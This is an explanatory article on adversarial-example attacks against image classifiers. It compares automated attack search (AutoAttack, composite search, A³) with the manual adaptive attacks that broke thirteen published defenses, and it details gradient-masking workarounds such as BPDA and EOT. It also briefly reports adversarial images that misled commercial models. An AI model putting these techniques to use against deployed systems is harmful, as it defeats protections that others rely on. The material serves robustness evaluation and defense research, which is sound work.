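# Automated attack search compared with hand-crafted attacks on defenses against adversarial examples

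## Adversarial examples, adaptive attacks and what a fair comparison requires

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in image classifiers in 2013. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) reproduces one of their cases, in which the network AlexNet mistakes a photograph of a dog for an ostrich after the attacker adds a faint pattern to it. Researchers have since proposed many defenses. Some change how the network learns, while others clean the input first or try to detect tampering.

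Researchers test a defense by attacking it and counting the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. The count depends heavily on who or what designed the attack. For years, the decisive attacks came from a small number of experts who studied one defense at a time and wrote code against it. Since 2020, researchers have built several tools to automate this work. Many of the published figures that seem to show whether the tools find what the experts find measure different things.

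### The threat model and robust accuracy

A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat it as part of the defense, because without one nobody could refute the defense's claims. In most work on image classifiers, the attacker has full access to the network and its weights (white-box access) and tries to cause any wrong label (an untargeted attack). A targeted attack tries to cause one particular wrong label. A defense may keep fresh random choices secret, but it may not rely on the secrecy of its method.

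What the attacker may do comes down to a number, ε. Under the most common rule, the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 lets every value move up or down by eight levels. Real attackers respect no such rule, as Carlini and colleagues concede. The rule does make robustness a well-defined quantity. For a model $f$ and test inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$ with true labels $y_1,\dots,y_N$, robust accuracy is

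$$\mathrm{RA}_\epsilon(f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ \min_{\|x'-x_n\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathbb{1}[f(x')=y_n].$$

An input counts toward robust accuracy only if the model classifies every permitted version of it correctly. Evaluators cannot check every version, so they run an attack, which proposes one altered version of each input, and report the accuracy that remains. The attack may miss a version that would fool the model, so the reported figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy. An attack is valid if its altered inputs stay within ε and fool the defended model itself, not a simplified copy of it. Of two valid attacks on the same model, the one that leaves the lower accuracy gives the closer estimate, whoever designed it.

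For the same reason, evaluators should pool their attacks by taking the worst result for each input, which can raise the measured error rate considerably. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) ran seven kinds of attack with 84 restarts on their own defense, using photographs of house numbers. The best single run produced an error rate of 23.6%, while taking the worst result for each image across all the runs produced 39.1%. For a network with ordinary adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples generated during the training process, the two figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Reporting only the best single run would have understated the error rate by 15.5 points for the new defense and 3.9 points for ordinary adversarial training.

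### Following the gradient, and defenses that hide it

Most attacks climb a gradient. The attacker picks a loss function $L$ that should be large when the model errs, computes how $L$ would change with each pixel, and nudges every pixel in the direction that raises it. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard version, starts from a random point within the limit and repeats the update

$$x_{i+1}=\mathrm{Proj}_\epsilon\big(x_i+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i}L(x_i,y))\big).$$

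Here α is the step size, the sign function keeps only the direction of change for each pixel, and Proj brings any pixel outside the limit back within it. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel with an original value of 100 moves two levels at a time and stays between 92 and 108.

An attack's success depends heavily on the choice of loss $L$. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class, so the attacker pushes that probability down. The margin loss (also called hinge loss) is the score of the strongest wrong class minus the score of the true class, and it is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the image. The two losses can rank images differently. Suppose that one altered image leaves the true class at 40% and two wrong classes at 30% each, while another leaves the true class at 45% and one wrong class at 50%. Cross-entropy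 is higher for the first image (0.92 against 0.80), but the model misclassifies only the second. An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy can therefore choose an image that fails to fool the model over one that succeeds.

A worse problem, called gradient masking, arises when a defense makes the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the inputs that fool the model. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of on/off bits (0.66 becomes 1111110000), so a small change to the pixel usually flips no bit and the gradient is zero. A network with this encoding kept 50% accuracy at ε = 0.031 when attacked by the researchers who proposed the defense. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) reduced its accuracy to 0% in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

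They did so with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defense unchanged to compute the model's output, but replaces the troublesome component with a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. If the defense applies JPEG compression, the stand-in can leave the image uncompressed. The attacker then compresses the image to compute the output, and uses the classifier's gradient at the compressed image as the gradient at the original. This works because the compression $g$ changes an image so little. If $g(x)\approx x$ and $f$ is the classifier, the gradient of $f(g(x))$ at a point $\hat{x}$ is close to the gradient of $f$ at $g(\hat{x})$. Each step is slightly wrong, and the attack usually needs more steps.

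Some defenses make a new random choice each time the model runs, so a gradient computed on one run may not help the attacker on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) addresses this by averaging the gradient over many random draws. Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on a defense that randomly resized each image and padded it with zeros before classifying it. The defense's original evaluation used an attack based on a small fixed set of resizing patterns and reported 32.8% accuracy, but EOT reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

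Since 2017, most defenses have been broken within a year or two of publication. That year Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defenses from the ICLR 2018 conference, found masked gradients in seven, and circumvented six of those completely and one partly. The adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues was one of the two whose claims held up. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that almost no defenses were evaluated with attacks designed for them in 2017, but a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. Even so, they broke all thirteen recent defenses they picked. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, still counted adversarial training as the only empirical defense to have lasted.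 *VanillaBench* (2026) lists 98 adversarially trained models from 2018 to 2024 for one standard setting alone, the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset at ε = 8/255. These models are partly robust within the limit they were trained for. Outside that setting, robustness is poor as of 2026. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, call visual robustness "largely unsolved". They computed images with plain PGD on public models and used them to mislead commercial systems whose weights they had never seen, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

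### Manual, fixed and searched attacks

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs after the defense is complete, knowing how it works and limited only by the threat model. The breaks of 2018 and 2020 were manual. A person read the paper and the code, guessed where the defense was weak, and built an attack around that guess, often several times over. Tramèr and colleagues concluded from the experience that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

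Automated tools use either fixed or searched attacks. A fixed attack runs the same procedure against every model. The usual one is AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks with no parameters to tune, which Croce and Hein published in 2020. A searched attack is the best one a program finds by trying many combinations of existing components against a particular defense. Composite attack search, by Mao and colleagues, looks for the best sequence of attacks. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) describes A³, a tool that also searches over loss functions and changes to the network. Changing the network produces a surrogate model, an altered copy that is easier to attack. A³ computes adversarial examples on the surrogate and then tests them on the original.

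The human expert and the automated tool start with different knowledge. Yao and colleagues give their tool only the model's implementation, and they note that an expert with the training data and the training algorithm is a stronger adversary. The expert has also read the paper describing the defense, so when the manual attack wins, some of its lead may come from what the expert learned there.

### Scoring a defense that may refuse to answer

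Some defenses reject inputs that look suspicious, and plain robust accuracy has no obvious place for a refusal. Stutz and colleagues proposed a robust test error that leaves refusals out of the count, and Yao and colleagues adopted it:

$$\mathrm{Rerr}=\frac{\text{inputs with an accepted version within }\epsilon\text{ that the model gets wrong}}{\text{inputs with any accepted version within }\epsilon}$$

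Robust accuracy is then 1 − Rerr, which reduces to the ordinary formula for a defense that never refuses. A defense could improve its score by refusing nearly everything, so Stutz and colleagues first set the refusal threshold to reject at most 1% of the clean inputs the model would have classified correctly.

Tramèr instead counts a defense that can reject inputs as successful on an example if the model accepts the clean input and classifies it correctly, and either rejects or correctly classifies each altered version. A stricter convention counts every rejection as an error. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) compares the two and points out that the more lenient one does not penalize a model for rejecting inputs with infinitesimally small changes.

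In a hypothetical example, the same model facing the same attacker can score 60%, 57% or 27%, depending on how rejections are counted. Of 100 test images, the model rejects every version of 5, including the clean one. For 38 of the other 95, the attacker finds a version that the model accepts but misclassifies. Robust test error is 38/95, or 40%, so robust accuracy is 60%. If the model accepts the remaining 57 clean images and classifies them correctly, it scores 57% under Tramèr's rule, because the 5 rejected clean images now count against it. If the attacker can also make the model reject a version of 30 of those 57 images, it scores 27% under the strict rule.

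Detectors with high scores deserve suspicion even before anyone attacks them. Tramèr proved that a detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust at ε/2. When the detector rejects an input, the classifier searches within ε/2 of it for a version that the detector accepts, and outputs that version's label. The search is far too slow for practical use, but when he applied the argument to 14 published detectors, the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed.

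### Conditions for a like-for-like comparison

A fair comparison requires running both attacks on the same trained model, with the same weights. Two models trained with the same recipe can differ in robustness, and a re-implementation can differ more. Authors do not always release their weights, and rebuilding a defense is slow. Carlini and colleagues recall that, for the ICLR 2018 study, rebuilding defenses took five times as long as attacking them. Yao and colleagues mark only 7 of their 24 test models as available from the defense's authors. For the other 17, a difference between their result and that of an earlier manual attack may partly reflect differences in training.

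The limit ε has to match too, and even rounding it can distort a comparison. The value 8/255 is about 0.0314, but many papers use 0.031 and some use 0.03. Among the comparisons that Yao and colleagues group under 8/255, one model uses 0.031 and another uses 0.03. Athalye and colleagues found that the network of Madry and colleagues kept over 70% accuracy at ε = 0.015 and 47% at 0.031, a loss of more than 5 points for each increase of 1/255 in ε. At that rate, lowering ε from 8/255 to 0.03 would raise accuracy by about 2 points, which is more than the difference between many rival attacks.

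Evaluators should also use the same test inputs. On 1,000 images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so two equally strong attacks on separate samples of that size can easily differ by 3 or 4 points by chance. Robust accuracy also depends on the denominator. Some papers divide by all test inputs, and others only by those the model classified correctly before the attack, as with the 32.8% above. A model with 85% clean accuracy and 51% robust accuracy over all inputs has 60% robust accuracy over the correctly classified ones.

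Whether differences in compute matter depends on what the comparison is meant to measure. If the question is how robust the defense is, the lower accuracy under attack is the better estimate, however long the attack took. Athalye and colleagues argue that capping an attacker's computation makes no sense, since a defense that takes ten times longer to break is no more robust. But if the question is whether a tool designs better attacks than a person does, a lead that comes from ten times as many restarts is weak evidence of better design. Reporting the compute used on both sides lets readers answer either question.

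A randomized defense should be tested several times on each input, and the evaluation must state how it combines the results. Suppose a model classifies each attacked image correctly half the time. A single trial per image gives 50% robust accuracy. With ten independent trials, robust accuracy is 0.1% if one error counts as a successful attack, but 99.9% if the attack must succeed all ten times. Athalye and colleagues used the last rule, the hardest for the attacker, against random resizing and padding, and still reduced robust accuracy to 0%.

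Now suppose that an expert and two automated tools have all attacked the same defense. The figures are invented, but the sizes are realistic.

| Attack | Trained model | ε | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | original | 8/255 | 45% |
| Tool P | original | 8/255 | 45% |
| Tool P | original | 7/255 | 50% |
| Tool Q | original | 8/255 | 49% |
| Tool Q | retrained copy | 8/255 | 45% |

Under the same conditions, Tool P matches the expert and Tool Q falls 4 points short. But if Tool P were tested at 7/255, readers would see 50% against 45% and conclude that the tool had missed something. If the original weights were unavailable and Tool Q were tested on a retrained copy that was slightly less robust, they would see 45% for both and conclude that Tool Q was as good as the expert.

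## How the automated tools choose their attacks

AutoAttack, composite attack search and A³ all reuse attacks that people invented, but they differ in how much they adapt those attacks to a particular defense.

### AutoAttack

By 2020, PGD was the usual test of a new defense, but its result depended on settings that each evaluator picked by hand. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many inflated robustness figures to a poor step size, the cross-entropy loss, or reliance on a single kind of attack. They wanted a test that would work on any model without tuning.

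Their version of PGD, called Auto-PGD or APGD, adjusts its own step size. The first step size is 2ε, enough to carry a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other. With AutoAttack's budget of 100 steps, APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
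- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since.

With ε = 8/255, for example, the initial step size is 16 levels. If only 16 of the first 22 steps (73%) raise the loss, APGD halves the step size to 8 and returns to the best image it has found. The checkpoints get closer together, so the attack explores widely at first and refines later. Each move also combines 75% of the new gradient step with 25% of the previous move, which keeps the large early steps from swinging back and forth.

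Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models, giving every attack the same budget. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy and on 37 with the margin loss. Most of the exceptions were defenses that seem to mask their gradients. Against those, PGD with a very large fixed step did better because it worked almost like a random search.

The second change was a new loss. A network first computes a raw score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose there are three classes, and the true class scores 3 while the others score 2 and 1. The true class then gets a probability of about 67%. If the defender multiplies every score by 200, the network makes the same decisions, but the probability of the second class falls to about e⁻²⁰⁰. Single-precision arithmetic rounds that to zero, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss also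 becomes zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss avoids this problem. If $z_i$ is the score of class $i$, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores, then

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{\left(\max_{i\neq y}z_i\right)-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

This is the margin loss divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same number scales both gaps by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. In the example it is (2 − 3)/(3 − 1) = −0.5 before the multiplication and (400 − 600)/(600 − 200) = −0.5 after it. Adding a constant to every score has no effect either, because the formula uses only differences between scores.

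The choice of loss can greatly change how robust a real defense appears. One CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.30% kept 79.67% accuracy under attack when APGD maximized cross-entropy, but only 41.16% when APGD maximized a targeted version of DLR. Croce and Hein found that nearly all of this network's cross-entropy gradients were zero, and that dividing its scores by a constant made PGD much more effective.

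AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image:

1. APGD with cross-entropy makes one untargeted run of 100 steps.
2. APGD with targeted DLR makes one run of 100 steps toward each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
3. FAB (fast adaptive boundary attack) looks for the smallest change that causes an error, also with 100 steps for each of nine target classes.
4. Square Attack changes square patches at random positions and keeps the changes that help. It uses the model's scores but no gradients, and it may query the model 5,000 times.

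FAB is targeted because its untargeted version needs a gradient for every class at every step, which takes too much computation on datasets with a hundred or a thousand classes.

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. This matters most when a defense completely defeats some of them. The k-winners-take-all defense, for example, makes the network's output jump abruptly as the input changes. FAB left this defense at its full clean accuracy of 79.28%, while the two versions of APGD reduced it to 39.99% and 32.34%. Square Attack, which needs no gradient, reduced it to 20.44%. Taking the worst result for each image gave 18.50%, which was still too high. AutoAttack always stops at 5,000 queries, but when Croce and Hein manually reran Square Attack with twice as many queries and ten restarts, accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%.

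On other models, a simpler sequence than the full ensemble is often enough, as Melis, Scionis and colleagues found in *Less is more* when they isolated each component's contribution on four robust models.

Randomized defenses need modified attacks. In their 2020 experiments, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step, which is a form of EOT, and used untargeted losses. They modified Square Attack to accept a change only if it helped on average over 20 runs of the model. They dropped FAB because its images lie almost exactly on the boundary between two classes, where a small random change in the classifier can undo the misclassification. For each image, they kept the result of the attack that did best on average over five runs.

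The released AutoAttack software has a version for randomized defenses, but it includes only gradient attacks, so a defense that masks its gradients can defeat all of them, according to *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024). The user also has to choose this version. If the standard version detects randomness, it prints an easily missed warning and continues. The project's GitHub page, *auto-attack*, dates the automatic checks to September 2021. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoAttackFix* that the software also decides whether an image is adversarial from a single run of the model, even when the model's output is random.

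Croce and Hein said the tool should become "the minimal test for any new defense". They did not present it as the strongest possible attack.

### Composite attack search

AutoAttack's four attacks work separately. *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) instead describes a method that chains attacks, so that each one starts from the image the previous one produced. An attack that fails to cause an error may still move the image close to a class boundary, which makes it easier for the next attack to succeed. Because the changes add up, the method brings the image back within ε between attacks. It also keeps the intermediate images, so an early success still counts if a later attack undoes it.

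The program has to choose an attack for each position in the chain, along with its strength (its own limit on pixel changes) and its number of steps. There are eight possible strengths and eight possible step counts. With a library of |A| operations and a chain of N attacks, the number of possible chains is

$$(8\times 8\times |A|)^N.$$

For attacks under the ℓ∞ limit, the library has seven operations:

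- FGSM, which takes a single gradient step
- PGD
- PGD with momentum
- PGD with the margin loss
- a multi-targeted attack, which aims at nine wrong classes in turn
- SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs
- an operation that does nothing, so that the search can return a shorter chain

With N = 3, the formula gives (8 × 8 × 7)³ = 89,915,392 chains, or about 90 million. This counts some chains more than once, because FGSM always takes one step and the do-nothing operation has no settings. Each position has only 5 × 64 + 8 + 1 = 329 different choices, which leaves at most about 36 million different chains.

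Testing every possible chain would be impractical, so Mao and colleagues use a genetic algorithm called NSGA-II. It starts by testing 20 random chains on the target model. In each of 40 generations, it then creates ten new chains by combining parts of good ones and making random changes, and tests those too. The search therefore tests about 420 chains, or one in every 214,000 of the total given by the formula. On CIFAR-10, the search uses 4,000 images from the training set, and the final evaluation uses the 10,000 test images.

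The search looks for chains that are both strong and cheap. For a chain $s$ and a model $F$, it minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_x \mathbb{1}[F(s(x))\neq y]+\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{N}t_i,$$

where $t_i$ is the number of steps in attack $i$. The first term rewards errors, and the second penalizes computation. With the published α of 0.001, an extra 200 steps cost as much as a fifth of one misclassified image. As the formula is written, then, cost matters mainly when two chains are almost equally strong.

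A search took three GPU-days and found stronger attack chains than random search, Bayesian optimization or reinforcement learning did. But the comparison with random search was uneven, because random search stopped after 100 chains and eight hours.

The chain the search found for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network is fairly conventional. It runs the multi-targeted attack for 50 steps, runs it again for 25, and then runs PGD with the margin loss for 125. Every attack uses the full limit of 8/255. Mao and colleagues either repeat the search for each defense or take a chain found on one model and apply it to others. The second option saves time, but the reused chain is a fixed attack, like AutoAttack. They warn that such chains may not transfer from one kind of defense to another.

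Their stated aim was to replace the manual choice and tuning of attacks, which they considered unreliable, especially when the evaluator does not know how a defense works. The search can choose and tune only the attacks in its library, and it never changes an attack's built-in loss or alters the network. If a defense makes gradients useless, SPSA is the only attack in the library that can avoid the problem, because it does not need the model's gradients.

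### A³

Yao and colleagues designed A³ for defenses that a better sequence of attacks would not break on its own. It first looks for a surrogate model that is easier to attack, then builds a sequence of attacks to run on that model. (An unrelated attack method from 2022 has nearly the same name and the same abbreviation.)

**Finding a surrogate.** A³ tries BPDA on every operation in the network where it can. The replacement can be the identity function, a small convolution layer, or two convolution layers with a nonlinear function between them. A³ trains the convolution layers to imitate the original operation. It then tries removing layers, and can remove any layer whose input and output have the same dimensions. For example, one defense in the test set adds a "reverse sigmoid" layer to the network's scores to obscure the gradient, and A³ can delete that layer.

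A³ chooses among these changes by running APGD with cross-entropy on each altered network and keeping the change that gives the strongest attack on the original. The best replacement depends on the defense. For thermometer encoding, the two-layer replacement reduced accuracy to 3.7%, compared with 18.5% for the identity function. For JPEG compression, the identity function worked best because the trained replacements tended to overfit. Since A³ tests every change with the same attack and loss, it can miss a change that would help only with another loss.

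A³ then builds a sequence of three attacks, choosing them one at a time. The attacks run independently, unlike the chained attacks of Mao and colleagues, and A³ returns the first successful result. The search is greedy. After choosing the first attack, A³ sets aside the images that this attack breaks and looks for the attack that does best on the rest. It chooses the third attack the same way and never changes an earlier choice.

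For each position in the sequence, the search works as follows:

1. A³ draws 100 of the images that have survived so far.
2. It tries 64 combinations of attack, loss and settings on them. A statistical model called a tree of Parzen estimators proposes each combination, based on how earlier ones performed.
3. It keeps the best 16 combinations and tests them again on 200 images.
4. It keeps the best 4, tests them on 400 images, and adds the winner to the sequence.

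Discarding weak candidates early and testing the rest more thoroughly is known as successive halving, although A³ keeps a quarter of the candidates each time. If enough images remain, its search requires 6,400 + 3,200 + 1,600 = 11,200 attacks on single images, compared with 640,000 for testing all 64 combinations on the full set of 10,000 images.

With so few images, several combinations may break the same number. A³ therefore rates an attack $a$ on model $f$ by

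$$\mathrm{score}(f,a,D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}\big(c_i-\lambda\, l_i\big),$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the attack fools the model on image $i$ and 0 if it does not, $l_i$ is the cross-entropy loss after the attack, and λ is a weight. The second term is there to break ties. Its minus sign is odd: taken literally, it favors the attack that leaves the true class more probable. The tie-breaker can also produce strange choices late in a sequence. When none of the candidates breaks any of the remaining images, it alone decides, and A³ may add a weak attack such as FGSM. Yao and colleagues consider this harmless, since no candidate would have helped.

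It is less clear how much the statistical model contributes. In a test on nine models, it beat random search by an average of 1.3 points and by 8.0 points at most. Yao and colleagues call random search competitive, which suggests that much of A³'s strength comes from the contents of its library.

**The library.** It has eight attacks. FGSM, PGD, APGD, FAB and Square Attack have all come up already. DeepFool repeatedly moves the image toward the nearest class boundary. C&W, named after Carlini and Wagner, looks for a small change that produces an error. NES estimates the gradient from many queries to the model. A³ can combine most of these with any of five losses:

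| Loss | What the attacker tries to do |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Lower the probability of the true class |
| Hinge (margin) | Raise the strongest wrong class above the true class |
| L1 | Lower the true class's score, ignoring the others |
| DLR | Close the margin relative to the gap between the first and third scores |
| Logit matching | Make the class scores resemble those of a natural image from another class |

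Each loss can be untargeted, targeted or the difference between the two. All except cross-entropy can use either raw scores or probabilities, which makes 27 variants. FAB and C&W keep their built-in losses. A³ also tunes numerical settings that AutoAttack fixes. APGD can take 20 to 500 steps, and Square Attack can make 1,000 to 8,000 queries. For randomized defenses, PGD and APGD can average up to 40 gradients per step.

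A³ limits each attack to between 0.5 and 3 seconds per image, depending on the size of the model, and rejects any attack that takes longer. This can exclude the attack needed to break a particular defense. When Yao and colleagues chose to raise the limit from 1 second to 30 for one defense, A³ selected the slow NES attack and robust accuracy fell from 63.56% to 17.70%.

The search also takes time. For the first model that Yao and colleagues evaluated, A³ took 88 minutes to find an attack, which then ran in 20 minutes, compared with 25 minutes for AutoAttack. The speed-ups they report exclude the search time.

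### What the tools can change, and what A³ took from experts

The tools' options under an ℓ∞ limit compare as follows:

| | AutoAttack | Composite attack search | A³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of attacks | Always the same four | Six, plus doing nothing | Eight |
| Where a later attack starts | Afresh | From the previous attack's result | Afresh |
| Number of steps | Fixed | Searched | Searched |
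| Loss function | Fixed | Fixed for each attack | Searched for most attacks |
| Network used to compute the attack | Original | Original | Original or surrogate |
| Averaging over random choices | In a separate version | Not searched | Searched for some attacks |

Most of A³'s additional options come from earlier manual attacks. Yao and colleagues studied how experts had broken defenses and found that they commonly tuned an attack's settings, replaced parts of the network, or changed the loss. BPDA and EOT come from 2018 work by Athalye and colleagues. Removing layers comes from Tramèr and colleagues, who also used nine objective functions to break the thirteen defenses they studied. Logit matching comes from older attacks that make the network's internal representation of an image resemble that of an image from another class. It lets the attacker avoid optimizing a complicated defense directly.

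A³ can recombine these ideas, but it cannot write a new loss or a new algorithm. For example, an expert who attacks a detector can include the detector's output in the loss and optimize against the classifier and the detector together. A³'s attacks don't use the detector's output while they run. The detector affects only the search score, which counts an image as a success if the model misclassifies it and the detector accepts it. A³ can therefore find an attack that happens to evade the detector, but it cannot optimize for evasion directly. Its library also lacks two techniques that experts had used against detectors: the backtracking in Stutz and colleagues' attack on their own defense, and Tramèr and colleagues' search along the line between the original and the adversarial image.

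Yao and colleagues claimed to automate only "some part of the process of finding adaptive attacks". They expected experts to keep inventing attacks and adding them to the library, while the tool handled the trial and error of combining them. In 2021 they thought no fully automated method could invent truly new attacks. They also named two weaknesses of the search: it does not account for an attack's running time when choosing what to try, and it starts from scratch on every model, even if it has just broken a similar one.

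## Case reports: thirteen defenses broken by hand in 2020

Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses in 2020 and recorded, in order, what made them suspicious, what they tried first, what failed and what worked. Most papers that break a defense present only the attack that worked. These case reports also show the experts' decisions, which an automated tool must either make as well or find a way around.

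### How the experts chose and attacked the defenses

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (Tramèr et al., 2020) covers thirteen defenses accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences. Tramèr et al. chose only defenses that clearly illustrated an idea. When two defenses rested on the same idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way, they picked one. The sample is therefore varied but not random, and breaking all thirteen does not show what share of published defenses would survive. They reported on every defense they had picked at the start, whatever the outcome, including some that turned out to fail for similar reasons.

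The designers of all thirteen defenses claimed white-box robustness. Tramèr and colleagues had the source code for every defense and attacked each one under the threat model its designers had chosen. They found no adaptive evaluation in four of the original papers. Before publishing, they offered their results to the designers, and twelve of the thirteen teams confirmed the breaks.

They first used the paper and code to form a hypothesis about the defense's weak point. Then they wrote a loss that gradient descent had a chance of optimizing, chose an algorithm to optimize it, and used each failure to revise the attack. They stayed as close as possible to plain PGD and added complexity only when simpler attacks failed, because a simple attack's failure is easier to diagnose.

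Sometimes reading the paper was enough to find a problem. The paper on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5, where the full range of a pixel is 1. An attacker with that limit can turn every image the same shade of gray, and a model given identical images can classify at most 10% of CIFAR-10 correctly. The published attack must therefore have missed most of the adversarial examples that existed. The designers had instead cited the accuracy curve that included this result as evidence against gradient masking.

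Six pieces of advice recur across the case reports:

- **Attack the whole defense.** If the defense processes the image before classifying it, the attacker should compute gradients through that step wherever possible.
- **Find the part that matters.** A complicated defense often depends on one or two components, and an attack on those is easier to optimize.
- **Change the objective.** Aiming at each wrong class in turn, or imitating the internal features of a clean image from another class, can be easier than simply pushing the model away from the right answer.
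- **Use a consistent loss.** A higher loss should always bring the attacker closer to success.
- **Try other ways to optimize the same loss.** These include more steps, more restarts and methods that use no gradients.
- **Train against a strong attack.** Several designers combined their defense with adversarial training but used a weak attack to generate the training examples. The result was less robust than adversarial training alone.

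Consistency is the least obvious of these. One of the thirteen defenses gives each class its own detector and picks the class with the highest detector score. Its designers attacked it by maximizing the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the true class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 3. An attack that adds 4 to both scores raises the loss from 3 to 7, but the model still answers correctly, so even a perfect optimizer could fail with this loss.

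### The thirteen results

The results are in several units because some defenses detect attacks, one limits how many pixels the attacker may change, and one protects speech recognition. Percentages are accuracies on CIFAR-10 unless marked otherwise in the table.

| Defense | Original evaluation | After the manual attack | ε | Change that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 50.0% | 0.16% | 8/255 | Estimate the gradient over a neighborhood |
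| The Odds Are Odd | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected | 8/255 | Match the scores of a clean image from another class; EOT |
| Generative classifiers | 29.7% (MNIST, without detector) | About 10% (MNIST); at most 1% (CIFAR-10) | 0.3 (MNIST); 8/255 (CIFAR-10) | Attack one of four loss terms; match a clean image's features |
| Robust sparse Fourier transform | Over 75% with 55 pixels changed (MNIST) | Median of 14.8 changed pixels needed | No ε; counts pixels | Compute gradients through the preprocessing |
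| Rethinking softmax cross-entropy | 24% | Under 0.5% | 0.031 | Minimize the distance to each wrong class's target vector |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% | 0.031 | Remove unstable operations; hinge loss; nine targets; five restarts |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% | 0.01 | Larger and more steps; restarts; a second attack |
| EMPIR | 13.5% at ε = 0.1 | 1.5% | 0.031 | Average three models' probabilities instead of counting votes |
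| Temporal dependency (speech) | Some attacks failed even with no limit | All succeeded; median change of 46 | No ε; measures distortion | Aim the start of the recording at the start of the target phrase |
| Mixup inference | About 57% | 43.9% | 8/255 | Average gradients over the random mixtures |
| ME-Net | 35%; 50% with adversarial training | 15%; 32% | 8/255 | EOT |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 30% and 55% (two versions) | 11% and 37% | 8/255 | Aim at one class and its detector at a time |
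| Turning a weakness into a strength | PGD succeeded 8.5% or 32% of the time at ε = 0.1, depending on the loss | 0% (CIFAR-10); under 1% (ImageNet); none detected | Same limits as the original | Binary search between the clean and the attacked image |

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs.

The EMPIR attack is stronger than the table's two percentages suggest, because Tramèr and colleagues allowed less than a third of the change to the input that the designers had allowed. The defenses with pixel and audio figures did not make the attacker's job much harder. An attacker needs to change about 15 pixels to fool an undefended digit classifier, and needs a median change of 41, on a scale of 65,536 levels, to fool the undefended speech system. The 24% for the cross-entropy defense is the accuracy at which Tramèr and colleagues started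 improving the attack. In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018) measured the 29.7% with PGD on the digit classifier alone. They published their results for the full ten-class CIFAR-10 task as a plot.

### Ensemble diversity

This defense trains several networks together and rewards them for differing in how they score the incorrect classes, so that an image that fools one is less likely to fool the rest. The design should not hide the gradient, so Tramèr and colleagues expected ordinary attacks to work.

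Two of the published results looked odd. At ε = 0.02, the ensemble scored 30.4%, above the 27.8% of a leading adversarially trained model. PGD also did worse than BIM, a nearly identical attack that starts from the clean image instead of a random point near it. The designers had run both attacks for ten steps of ε/10, which can move a pixel by ε at most. That is just enough to reach the edge of the permitted range from the clean value, but not enough to cross the range from a random starting point near one edge, which may explain why PGD did worse.

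Tramèr and colleagues took the designers' own code and trained weights and changed one thing after another:

1. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%.
2. Raising the number of steps to 50 left 20%.
3. Raising it to 250 left 10%, and further steps made no difference.
4. Attacking each image three times left 7%.
5. Adding a different attack, named B&B after Brendel and Bethge, left 5%.
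6. Repeating B&B a few times on the remaining images left 0%.

Unlike PGD, B&B starts from a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies, then follows the boundary between right and wrong answers back toward the clean image. This is probably why it succeeded on images where PGD had failed. The designers could not have used B&B because it did not exist when they published their defense. But the defense had already lost 38 of the 48 points by step 3, and the steps up to then had changed only two settings.

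### k-winners-take-all

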